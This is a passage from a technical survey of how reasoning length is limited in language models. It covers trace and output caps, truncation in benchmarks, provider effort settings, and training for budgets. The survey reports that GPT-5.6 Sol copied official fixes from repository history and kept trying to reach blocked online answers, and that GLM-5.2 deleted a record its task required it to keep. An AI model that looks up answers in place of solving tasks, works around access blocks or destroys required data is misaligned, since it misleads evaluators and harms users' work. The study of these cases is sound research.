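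A trace limit of zero is not quite the same as no-think mode either. For some models in *S1Arena-MM*, accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with an empty trace than with thinking switched off, although the models generated no reasoning tokens in either case. The two prompts differ slightly, by a flag or a line that sets the reasoning effort.

### Limits on the total output

Many deployers and researchers use a simpler control: they cap the length of the whole response. Verma notes that such limits originally suited tasks with short outputs, such as a one-letter classification. They can work very badly when the model has to write out its reasoning before answering.

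Verma tested this with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems, changing only the maximum length. Thinking mode was apparently off, so the model's working was part of its answer.

| Maximum output (tokens) | Accuracy | Responses that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
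| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came between 128 and 512 tokens, where most responses began to fit within the limit. Where that jump occurs depends on the set-up as well as the model. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same problems with thinking off and a limit of 256 tokens, and it scored 87.5%. Only about 11% of its responses hit the limit, compared with 59% in Verma's run, perhaps because the prompts differed.

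Turning thinking on makes a total limit much more harmful, because the trace comes first and can use everything, as it did in Verma's 256-token run with thinking on. Nie and colleagues measured the same effect at a limit of 512 tokens. Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. They break the second figure down as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(b)=F(b)\,\alpha_c+\big(1-F(b)\big)\,\alpha_t$$

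where $F(b)$ is the share of responses that finish within the limit $b$, $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of those that finish, and $\alpha_t$ is the accuracy of those that don't. At 512 tokens, 37.4% finished and 99.0% of these were right, while only 31.8% of the rest were right:

$$0.374\times 99.0\%+0.626\times 31.8\%=56.9\%$$

Lenient scoring inflated even the 31.8%. When a response stopped without an answer, the scoring software searched the unfinished text and, if nothing else matched, took the last number in it. Without this, overall accuracy would have been below 6%. The responses that finished early were probably to easier problems, so the 99.0% doesn't mean that nearly all the unfinished responses would have been right with more room.

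A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse under the same 512-token limit. It scored 95.5% with thinking off, but only 18.4% with thinking on because it wrote longer traces and only 0.7% of them finished. A deployer who upgrades a model and keeps the old limit could therefore lose most of the model's accuracy.

Limiting only the trace gives a very different result from limiting the total to the same number of tokens. In Nie and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B with thinking on scored 18.0% with 256 tokens in total. Oladri and colleagues applied a 256-token limit to the trace of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 GSM8K problems, and the model kept at least 95% of the 74.0% it scored without a trace limit. The two tests used different models, but Oladri and colleagues also allowed 10,000 tokens in total, so some of the reasoning may have continued in the answer.

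### Mistaking truncation for incapacity

Benchmarks usually score a response that runs out of tokens the same as a wrong answer, so a reader who sees only the score can mistake a short limit for a weak model. Verma recommends reporting the truncation rate, the share of responses cut off at the limit. If the rate is high, the tester should raise the limit until truncation almost disappears and the score stops rising. If the rate is already near zero, something other than the limit explains a low score.

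Another check is to force an answer from the unfinished reasoning. *ThinkBit* (2026) compares compressed versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With up to 32,000 thinking tokens and no forced answer, one of the paper's own versions scored 39.0% and a version in an existing format, Q2_K, scored 27.8%. When the software forced an answer after 1,000 thinking tokens, they scored 40.6% and 41.4% respectively. The Q2_K version could solve about as many problems, but it finished its reasoning on fewer of them.

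Nie and colleagues ran a similar test on 106 harder problems where every trace hit a 1,024-token limit. Scoring the cut-off text gave an accuracy of 10.4%. When they passed the same kind of unfinished trace to the model with thinking off to write a separate answer, accuracy rose to 35.8%. About a quarter of these problems had therefore looked too hard for the model only because it had no chance to write an answer.

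Sometimes a failure to finish does reveal a weakness in the model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that kept reasoning indefinitely on some prompts and scored close to zero without a limit on reasoning length. The developers used vLLM's limiter to end the reasoning at 32,000 tokens. They suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, since larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

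Oladri and colleagues found the same problem on 200 AIME problems. At 10,000 tokens, 43.5% of traces were still going, and only 11.5% of those responses were correct, compared with 96.5% of those that finished. They used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token. DeepSeek advises against this for these models because it can cause repetition, so the share of unfinished traces may be lower in ordinary use. When a model is stuck in a loop, raising the limit only produces more repetition, and the tester learns more by forcing an answer.

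### Choosing a limit for code generation

A limit is harder to choose for programming tasks, because the answer itself can be long. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested seven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of programming tasks. Each response could use 32,000 tokens in total. They counted a response as an overflow if the model used all of its tokens without finishing its reasoning, and so wrote no code.

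Overflow was rare on simple functions and common on competition problems, where several models overflowed on more than half the tasks. About 94% of the overflowing traces contained a loop, in which the model repeated a long stretch of text at least three times. Among traces that passed 16,000 tokens and still led to an answer, 99% contained no loop. A limit at 16,000 tokens would therefore stop many loops, but it would also cut short some reasoning that would have led to an answer. Greedy decoding may have inflated the number of loops here too.

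Twist and colleagues first tried asking the models to reason less. This worked best with Qwen3-8B, whose overflow rate fell from 21.4% to 3.6% when prompted to consider a few main aspects of the task instead of working step by step. But every prompt made overflow more common in OpenReason-7B, an NVIDIA model, and two other models still overflowed on more than 34% and 45% of tasks under their best prompts. A direct request to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens had little effect on most models. It helped most with OLMo3-7B, where the share of traces over the limit fell from 36% to 22%.

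The researchers then forced the transition to the answer at limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000. By design, a forced transition controls trace length better than a prompt. A moderate limit also raised the share of tasks solved by CodeReason-7B, which NVIDIA trained for programming, by almost 20 percentage points compared with no limit. For Llama-R1-8B, the best limit cut the tokens generated per correct solution from about 300,000 to 61,000.

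No single limit worked for all the models. Most improved sharply over the first few thousand tokens of reasoning and then levelled off. OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning, though more reasoning generally helped it on the harder programming problems. The two larger Qwen models also kept improving at higher limits on hard problems, but needed only a few thousand tokens for short questions about what a piece of code does.

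These best limits make the method look somewhat better than it would in use, because Twist and colleagues picked them after seeing the results, while a deployer has to choose before the question arrives. A deployer can sensibly test several limits on a sample of the actual work, but the chosen limit will still be too short for some questions and wasteful for others.

### What the limit guarantees

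A working limiter guarantees that the reasoning trace in a single call to the model won't exceed a set length, whatever the input. Documents, web pages and other outside text can lengthen the model's reasoning, which is a reason to enforce a limit rather than rely on the model's usual behavior.

The guarantee depends on the software applying the limit. In a vLLM forum post, *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, a user converting document pages into structured data reports that the limit had no effect and produced no error. On some pages the model apparently wrote its reasoning as ordinary text without an opening marker, so a counter that starts at the marker might have missed it even if the setting had been applied. According to the release notes for vLLM 0.21.0 (May 2026), speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by drafting several tokens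 ahead and then checking them, "now respects" thinking budgets. This wording implies that earlier versions did not enforce the limit properly when speculative decoding was on. A deployer should therefore test the limiter on a prompt that normally produces a long trace, and test it again after updating the software.

Limiters also differ in what they do if the model opens a second reasoning section after the forced ending. vLLM's limiter closes the new section at once. NVIDIA's limiter switches off after forcing the first ending, so it would presumably let a second section run until the model closed it or reached the total limit.

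An answer that arrives on time may still be bad. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) tests whether models consider a wider range of explanations when the evidence calls for it. None of Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces finished within 2,048 tokens, and forcing them to end produced a valid answer in every condition. But when the model had to draw the evidence from a history of past observations, its decision barely changed with the history at any limit the researchers tried.

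In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models have to agree on the right actions to take on a bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 games with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking limited to 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no limit. With limited thinking, fewer games timed out before the team acted than with thinking off (41, down from 75), but more ended in a wrong action (109, up from 97).

A trace limit also doesn't restrict the model's total work, since an agent can make more calls and a model can keep reasoning in its answer. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model told to give its final answer sometimes used the space left for that answer to keep correcting itself, until it reached the total limit mid-sentence.

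An overseer can contain this by limiting both the trace and the total, but the gap between the two limits has to suit the task. For an arithmetic problem, a gap of a hundred tokens may be enough for the answer and leave little room for more reasoning. A long program may need several thousand, and the limiter cannot detect whether the model is using them for code or for more deliberation.

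## Requested limits and how closely models follow them

Someone who uses a commercial model through its maker's service cannot install a limiter. They can cap the total output, but otherwise they can only request more or less thinking, in one of three ways. A token target is a sentence in the prompt, such as "think for at most 500 tokens", which the model reads like any other instruction. A budget field is a number sent with the prompt through the provider's API, the interface that lets other software call the model. An effort setting is a level, such as low or high, that is usually sent the same way.

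The provider's software may enforce the number entered in a budget field, convert it into an effort level or ignore it, and the user often can't tell which. The field therefore doesn't guarantee an exact limit, though it looks the most dependable option because it takes an exact number.

### What the providers promise

In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all direct users to control how much a model thinks by choosing a level. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its sample request, says that effort "guides the model on how much to think". OpenAI's levels range from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them.

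For models with adaptive thinking, which decide for themselves how much to think, Anthropic recommends controlling thinking with the effort setting. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* describes effort as a "behavioral signal" that raises or lowers the baseline, while Claude still adjusts its work to the problem. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls effort a calibrated control and warns that instructions in the prompt are sensitive to wording. The numeric thinking budget remains only as a "legacy" field on some models. Anthropic firmly promises only that Claude never generates more than the maximum the user sets for thinking and answer combined.

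Google has also deprecated its numeric thinking budget, and Gemini 3 instead takes a thinking level of low, medium or high (Potash, 2026, *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*).

None of these descriptions specifies a number of tokens for any level, so a user who thinks a model reasoned for too long at "low" can't check that against a stated limit.

### Asking for a number of tokens

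Verma tested token targets on two open-weight models, using grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Verma prompted the models to reason in under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, but no software enforced the target. The results are averaged over five random seeds.

| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Qwen3-8B: adherence error | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B: adherence error | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy |
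|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | +0.69 | 92.0% | 397 | +0.55 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | +0.30 | 90.0% | 479 | −0.06 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | −0.28 | 89.3% | 565 | −0.45 | 96.7% |

For Qwen3-8B, the errors at the smallest and largest targets are

$$\frac{433-256}{256}\approx 0.69 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{735-1{,}024}{1{,}024}\approx -0.28$$

Verma asked the model to stay under the target, so overshoot matters more than shortfall here. Using 735 tokens out of 1,024 followed the prompt, and only 15.7% of responses went over that limit. At 256 tokens, where the limit would have saved money, 82.5% went over.

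Verma concludes that each model drifts towards a length that the problem determines. Quadrupling the target still raised Qwen3-8B's average reasoning length by 70% and the larger model's by 42%.

Ignoring the signs, the errors average 0.42 for Qwen3-8B and 0.35 for the larger model.

Accuracy hardly changed with the target, probably because these problems need only a few hundred tokens of reasoning. The models might follow a target more closely on problems where longer reasoning helps. But when Twist and colleagues asked for at most 8,000 reasoning tokens on harder programming tasks, most of their models barely responded to the limit.

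### Sending a budget through the API

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive bias in language models, used a budget field to request at most 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens. It sent its requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to many companies' models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did no thinking at a budget of zero and averaged between 116 and 118 thinking tokens at each of the other three budgets. According to the gateway's documentation, OpenAI's reasoning models accept only an effort level, so the gateway converts the number into one, which explains why the three budgets produced nearly the same amount of reasoning.

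The documentation doesn't cover how hosts of open-weight models handle the requested token budget. R1 and Qwen3 averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 thinking tokens at every setting, including zero. When the budget was 1,024 tokens, 79% of R1's responses and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it. These two models apparently never received the budgets or never followed them, so someone who assumed that the budget field worked would have mistakenly reported results for four different budgets.

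A provider can also ignore a requested numeric budget without warning. Potash found that when a request to Gemini 3 contained only the old numeric budget, the service used the model's default level and returned no error. Software written for the earlier control would keep running, and its owner might notice the change only from the bill.

Even a budget that reaches the model may be too high to limit its thinking. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote programs for simulated robots and revised them after seeing how they performed. Claude Opus 5 had a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens in some sessions and 4,000 in others.

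| Opus 5 | 32,000-token budget | 4,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking while writing the first program | 17,800 | 18,600 |
| Thinking while revising after feedback | 21,200 | 15,400 |
| Thinking per turn | 420 | 387 |

These are medians, and the first two are for a whole session. Chen and colleagues call the two sets of sessions indistinguishable. That is clearly true of the first row but more debatable for the second, where sessions with the smaller budget had about a quarter less thinking.

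The budget applied to each request separately, and a session had about 40 turns, so a model that thinks for around 400 tokens per turn rarely comes near even the smaller limit.

Another explanation is Potash's report that Opus 5 ignores token budgets altogether. The robot sessions can't settle which explanation is right. Settling it would require running Opus 5 on a task that normally takes it far more than 4,000 thinking tokens in a single request. Chen and colleagues sensibly treat the sessions as repeated samples of one model. After two rounds of feedback, the programs succeeded 81% of the time with the larger budget and 74% with the smaller, and a reader who trusted the labels could easily have attributed the gap to longer thinking.

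### Does effort set a ceiling or multiply the work?

Researchers disagree about what effort settings do. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* ran two of OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning task, and compared the length of their traces with the time people take over the same problems. The effort setting made almost no difference to how closely trace length tracked human time. Across the six tasks, the correlation between the averages of the two was 0.89 at all three levels.

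The paper bases its case for a ceiling on the small changes in trace length, especially those on the 168 arithmetic problems that made up two of the six tasks.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, come close to the opposite view. They tested eight newer models on four benchmarks: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the benchmarks take a single response per attempt. AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. In the other two, the model works as an agent over many calls. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and they used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve fixing real software.

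Sun and colleagues compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not help. On these tasks, a model's most expensive level cost up to 42 times as much as its cheapest. The researchers conclude that the effort setting acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like an upper limit that the model stays below on easy tasks.

Raising the effort setting usually raises cost, but the factor varies by model and benchmark, with 42 as the extreme. Going from low to extra-high effort multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's cost by 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude Sonnet 5's by 3.0 on Terminal-Bench. On a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, cost at the highest reasoning level was 1.8 to 25.6 times cost at the lowest across eight models. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost less at max than at high.

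Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. The GPT-OSS paper counts tokens in a single trace, while Sun and colleagues count the price of the whole job, including the text the model has to read. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol always solved, its average cost rose from \$0.27 at the low setting to \$1.24 at extra-high. Of that \$0.97 increase, \$0.43 was for input, which a count of tokens in each trace would leave out. The model made 28.4 calls per task, up from 14.7, and reread the growing history of its work each time.

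The measure can't be the whole explanation, because effort also changes single responses. GPT-5.6 Luna made only one call per attempt, yet its accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at extra-high. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini on five of the same problems. The model got four right at both low and high effort, but high effort cost four times as much on average. Five problems are too few to estimate the cost ratio precisely, though a true ratio near 1.0 looks unlikely.

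The task probably matters a great deal, because easy sums leave little for higher effort to add, whereas an agent can always run one more test on a program that already works. The larger differences that the GPT-OSS models showed on tasks with longer traces do not favour a ceiling, since a multiplier would produce them too. Multiplying by 1.5, for example, adds 25 tokens to a 50-token trace and 500 to a 1,000-token one. Only the flat result on arithmetic is evidence against a multiplier.

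The models also differ in how developers trained their effort levels, so "high" may not mean the same thing in two models. The GPT-OSS scale stops at high, while most of the newer models have levels above it. Nobody has yet run the newer models on the same arithmetic problems and counted the tokens in each trace, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models.

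For now, an overseer should not rely on either description. "Ceiling" is the more dangerous because it suggests that an effort setting prevents very long reasoning, which it may not. In Potash's test, one copy of a model had to identify a hidden Wikipedia paragraph by asking another copy yes-or-no questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort used between 30,000 and 61,000 tokens for reasoning in a single call and reached its 64,000-token output limit before finishing its answer. Potash found that raising the limit didn't help, because the reasoning grew to fill it.

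The failure was also easy to misread. Potash's software didn't recognise the label that Google's service uses for a truncated response, so it picked sentences out of the unfinished reasoning and played them as moves, and Gemini lost all eight of the largest games. When Potash reran Gemini at medium effort, it won six of those eight and 55 of 68 games overall, one fewer than the best model.

### What a higher setting buys

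Higher effort usually raises a model's overall score, but the model may fail some tasks it solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models solved at least one task at its lowest effort level that it failed at its highest. When Sun and colleagues raised Sol's effort from high to extra-high, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

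Much of this may be luck, since each agentic task ran only once at each effort level. A model with an even chance of solving a task at any setting would succeed at low effort and fail at high effort in a quarter of such comparisons.

Sun and colleagues checked this with published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four times at the higher. Losses occurred between every pair of neighbouring levels. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained seven tasks and lost twelve going from high to extra-high effort. But the researchers put the losses at rates comparable to chance, so the results don't show that more effort makes particular tasks harder. Still, a user who pays for a single run at the highest level may see it fail a task that a cheaper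 run would have solved.

Effort also changed how the agents worked. The original SWE-Bench Pro gives the model a copy of the software's repository, whose history can contain the fix the task asks for. Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. In one case, the model with reasoning off fixed the fault in 15 calls for \$0.19. At extra-high it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix and copied it over its own. That took 27 calls and cost \$1.00.

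Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. Sol still tried to look up the answer online on 68.2% of tasks at the extra-high setting, compared with 9.1% at the low setting.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks solved | Low | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|
| Original SWE-Bench Pro | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Corrected version | 59.1% | 59.1% |

Sol's whole advantage at extra-high effort disappeared, though 44 tasks are too few to rule out a small real gain. Some other models still gained from higher effort. Kimi K3, for example, rose from 54.5% at low to 70.5% at max in the corrected version. But all eight models did worse at their highest level once they could no longer access the answers. A benchmark that leaves answers accessible will therefore overstate the value of effort, because the agents that work longest are also the most likely to find them.

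The other main change was more checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. The extra checks cost money without changing the result. Checks can also miss important errors. On a repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 checked more at max effort but also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a record that the task required it to keep. Its run at lower effort passed.

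### Starting low and escalating after failure

If neither the lowest nor the highest reasoning level is best for every task, a user might let the model pick. Sun and colleagues gave models the task description and asked them to choose the lowest level that would suffice. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

What worked better was to start at the lowest reasoning level and retry at the highest only if an outside check found that the first attempt had failed. Let $c_L$ and $c_H$ be the average costs of an attempt at each level, and $p_L$ the share of tasks the model solves at the low one. This policy costs $c_L+(1-p_L)c_H$ on average, which is less than always paying $c_H$ when

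$$p_L>\frac{c_L}{c_H}$$

If a low-effort attempt costs a quarter as much as a high-effort one, starting at low effort and retrying failures at high effort saves money when low effort solves more than a quarter of the tasks. This estimate slightly overstates the savings, because tasks that fail at low effort are probably harder than average and so cost more at high effort.

The median saving compared with always using the highest level was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 solved 84.3% of tasks with this policy, against 73.0% at max alone, and cost 30.5% less. Four other models also solved more tasks but cost more, and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88.3% more.

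The policy never solved fewer tasks than the highest level alone, but this was guaranteed because the researchers calculated its results from existing runs and counted every success at either level. A fairer comparison also gives the alternatives a second attempt. On DeepSWE, two attempts by Sol at low effort solved 59.6% of tasks for \$1.69 each. Low followed by extra-high solved 76.8% for \$3.80, and two attempts at extra-high solved 79.9% for \$6.04. Compared with two attempts at extra-high, starting low solved about three percentage points fewer tasks and cost over a third less.

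All of this depends on a reliable way to detect failure. A programmer may have tests that a correct fix must pass. The AIME and GPQA results relied on answer keys, which people don't have for questions they need answered, so the savings there are more of an upper limit than a forecast. A user who can't check the result doesn't know when to escalate. Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to a "credence good", the economists' term for something whose value buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a repair that may not have been necessary.

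### Default levels and off switches

A request that omits the effort setting gets a default level. When Moon surveyed the defaults in July 2026, the three GPT-5.6 models used medium, while Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used high. According to Anthropic's documentation, Opus 4.8 also kept thinking off unless the user asked for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no effort control. An overseer has to look up the exact model, since the effect of omitting the setting can differ even between models from the same company.

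Moon then compared requests to Sonnet 5 that set effort to high with requests that left effort out. Moon registered the comparison, fixing the methods before looking at the results. Moon ran each kind of request five times on each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems.

| Claude Sonnet 5 | Effort set to high | Effort left out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
| Average cost per call | \$0.0803 | \$0.0700 |
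| Median cost per call | \$0.0417 | \$0.0409 |

Some requests set effort to high explicitly and others omitted the setting, which also defaulted to high. Anthropic's documentation says the two are equivalent, but the explicit requests cost 15% more on average, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of \$0.002 to \$0.020 per call. The difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

The two requests may differ in some undocumented way. A more mundane explanation is that Moon always queued the explicit request before the one without a setting, so any change at the provider between the two calls would look like an effect of the setting. The medians are almost equal, and most of the gap comes from a few calls with very high values.

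Such calls make the cost of any one request hard to predict. On one problem, five identical requests at high effort cost between \$0.0006 and \$0.39, a ratio of about 600 to 1. Only the most expensive one gave the right answer. Anyone who compares two effort levels on a few runs could therefore mistake this variation for an effect of the setting.

Moon also tried to turn thinking off. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 accepted the request. For Claude Fable 5, the service returned an unsupported-mode error, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of that model's adaptive thinking as always on. Users of Fable 5 could lower the effort but could not turn thinking off. According to Docker, whose agent software passes such settings on to models, older OpenAI reasoning models still produce hidden reasoning tokens when the user sets Docker's thinking budget to "none". From GPT-5.6 onwards, "none" disables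 reasoning.

Where the off switch works, turning reasoning off can have a different effect from lowering effort one step below low. Inkling solved 28 of the 44 original SWE-Bench Pro tasks with reasoning off, but only 8 at low effort. Switching reasoning off can also raise costs. On agentic tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls at none and 5.4 at low, and running it at none cost 4.6 times as much as at low. The reasoning charges disappeared, but the extra calls raised input charges from \$0.0021 to \$0.0258.

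## Training a model to keep to a budget

Most models have not been trained to connect a request for 500 tokens of reasoning with an actual length. Developers can teach this, usually through reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on both correctness and length. Some vary the budget during training and state it in the prompt, so that the model learns what the number means. Others train under one fixed limit, often to save computation, and the model may keep its reasoning short even when a user later allows far more.

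### Rewarding a requested length

An early and influential version came from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model already trained on competition mathematics. To each training question they added an instruction such as "Think for 1,200 tokens", with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then rewarded each response $y$ by

$$r=\mathbb{I}(y=y_{gold})-\alpha\,|n_{gold}-n_y|$$

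Here $\mathbb{I}(y=y_{gold})$ is 1 if the response gives the correct answer $y_{gold}$ and 0 if it does not. The requested length is $n_{gold}$, the length of the whole response is $n_y$, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each token of difference between the two, which they set at 0.0003. Unlike an ordinary length penalty, which penalizes every token, this one penalizes a response for being longer or shorter than requested. They called the resulting model L1-Exact.

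Many users want a maximum rather than an exact length, so Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1-Exact further with a second reward to produce L1-Max:

$$r=\mathbb{I}(y=y_{gold})\cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{gold}-n_y)+\delta,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The constant $\delta$ is 0.5, so a correct response that uses exactly its budget earns 0.5, and one that runs slightly over still earns more than a wrong response.

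Suppose the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens and the model writes two correct responses, one of 600 tokens and one of 1,400. With $\alpha$ set to 0.0003 in both formulas, the responses score as follows.

| Reward | 600 tokens | 1,400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 | 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 |
| Maximum length | 0.12 + 0.5 = 0.62 | −0.12 + 0.5 = 0.38 |

The exact-length reward gives the two responses the same score, while the maximum-length reward gives the shorter one a higher score. Both rewards put correctness well ahead of length. A wrong response of exactly 1,000 tokens scores 0 under both, and a correct response scores below 0 under the exact-length reward only if it misses its target by more than 3,333 tokens. The maximum-length reward gives every wrong response 0, so the model has no direct incentive to shorten failed attempts, which are often long.

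Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1-Exact with requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens.

| Questions | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Root-mean-square error after 500 more training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3% | 18% | 10% |
| General reasoning | 21% | 31% | 17% |
| General knowledge | 41% | 43% | 33% |

The mean error in the first column understates how far responses miss the budget, because errors from responses that are too long and too short cancel out. The root-mean-square error, which squares each miss before averaging, better shows how far a single response strays. For mathematics it was six times the mean error. The model kept to its budget much less closely on subjects outside the training data, especially when the prompt asked for a long response to a knowledge question that needed little reasoning. More training improved adherence everywhere but slightly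 reduced accuracy for long responses.

L1 was also more accurate than budget forcing. When Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to the same starting model, it scored 20 to 25 percentage points lower than L1 at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. This was partly because budget forcing often cut the reasoning off midway, while L1 had learned to reach an answer within its budget.

L1 compares less favourably with uncontrolled models. On AIME 2025, the starting model scored 27.3%, a version retrained with a 4,000-token cap but no length targets scored 25.4%, and L1-Exact scored 22.5%. These gaps are uncertain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The starting model had also been trained with room for 24,000 tokens, whereas L1's training allowed only about 4,000.

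### Reminding the model how much is left

L1 is given its budget once, at the start, and then has to keep track of its own length for up to several thousand tokens. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the serving software insert reminders, using eight special control tokens that each stand for a fraction of the budget. The software inserts one every 500 tokens when the budget is 4,000 tokens, and every 250 when it is 2,000. The model therefore needs to learn only eight signals, whatever the budget.

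Training had two stages. Wen and colleagues first took about 41,000 worked solutions, rounded each one's length up to the next multiple of 50 to get a budget, and inserted the control tokens at the right places. The model learned from these examples what the tokens mean. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that gave 70% of its weight to a correct answer, 15% to the right format and 15% to length. The length part is

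$$\max\left(1-\gamma\left(\frac{B-|y|}{B}\right)^2,\ 0\right)$$

where $B$ is the budget and $|y|$ the length of the response. The factor $\gamma$ is 1 for a response within budget and 16 for one that exceeds it. A response a quarter shorter than its budget keeps 94% of the length reward, and a response a quarter longer loses all of it.

Wen and colleagues began the reinforcement learning with a budget of 6,000 tokens, reduced it in steps to 2,000, and ended with a mixture of all the budgets. The table gives the percentage of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 responses that finished within budget.

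| Training so far | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 6,000 only | 47.0 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 85.6 |
| Reduced in steps to 2,000 | 86.8 | 95.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Mixed budgets added | 79.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

Training with a budget of 2,000 tokens also improved adherence to a budget of 10,000. The model had probably learned partly to write less generally, which would help it stay within any budget even if it ignored the reminders. Adding the mixed budgets raised accuracy at 10,000 tokens from 85.2% to 87.4%, but more responses then exceeded the smallest budget.

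Accuracy was higher with the reminders than without them, and higher when they marked fractions of the budget than when they came at fixed intervals of 50 or 250 tokens. On AIME 2024, however, the trained model scored 28.90% with 10,000 tokens, barely above the original model's 28.88%. Wen and colleagues did not compare their model with L1, so it is unclear whether repeated reminders keep a model closer to its budget than a single instruction does.

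As well as training the model, they used serving software that stopped the reasoning at the limit and allowed 50 more tokens for the answer. At a budget of 2,000 tokens, the software had to stop the reasoning in about a fifth of the responses.

### Training separate effort levels

Few users know how many tokens a problem needs, which is one reason providers offer effort settings. OpenAI has not published the full method behind its own, but He, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkDial*, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to have similar low, medium and high modes. They aimed to halve the reasoning tokens at medium effort with an accuracy loss below 10%, and to cut them by three quarters at low effort with a loss below 15%.

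They first built examples of each mode. They used complete reasoning traces for high effort, and cut the traces to about half their length for medium and a quarter for low. To each shortened trace they added a sentence saying it was time to stop, then had a model write a new answer. They kept only examples with correct answers, and gave each mode its own system prompt. The low-effort prompt says that time is extremely limited, and the high-effort prompt says that it is unlimited.

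Reinforcement learning then ran for 95 steps without any reward for brevity, so that the model could reach its best accuracy first. For another 40 steps, He and colleagues added a reward for responses that were shorter than others to the same question. The reward's weight was 0 at high effort, 0.5 at medium and 1 at low.

The examples were essential for keeping the modes apart. On AIME 2024, the high mode reached 108% of the accuracy of a comparison model trained without effort levels. When He and colleagues left the examples out, it reached only 85%, because the reward for short responses at low and medium effort also discouraged long reasoning at high effort. But doubling the examples from about 6,000 to 12,000 shortened the reasoning in all three modes and lowered the model's best accuracy.

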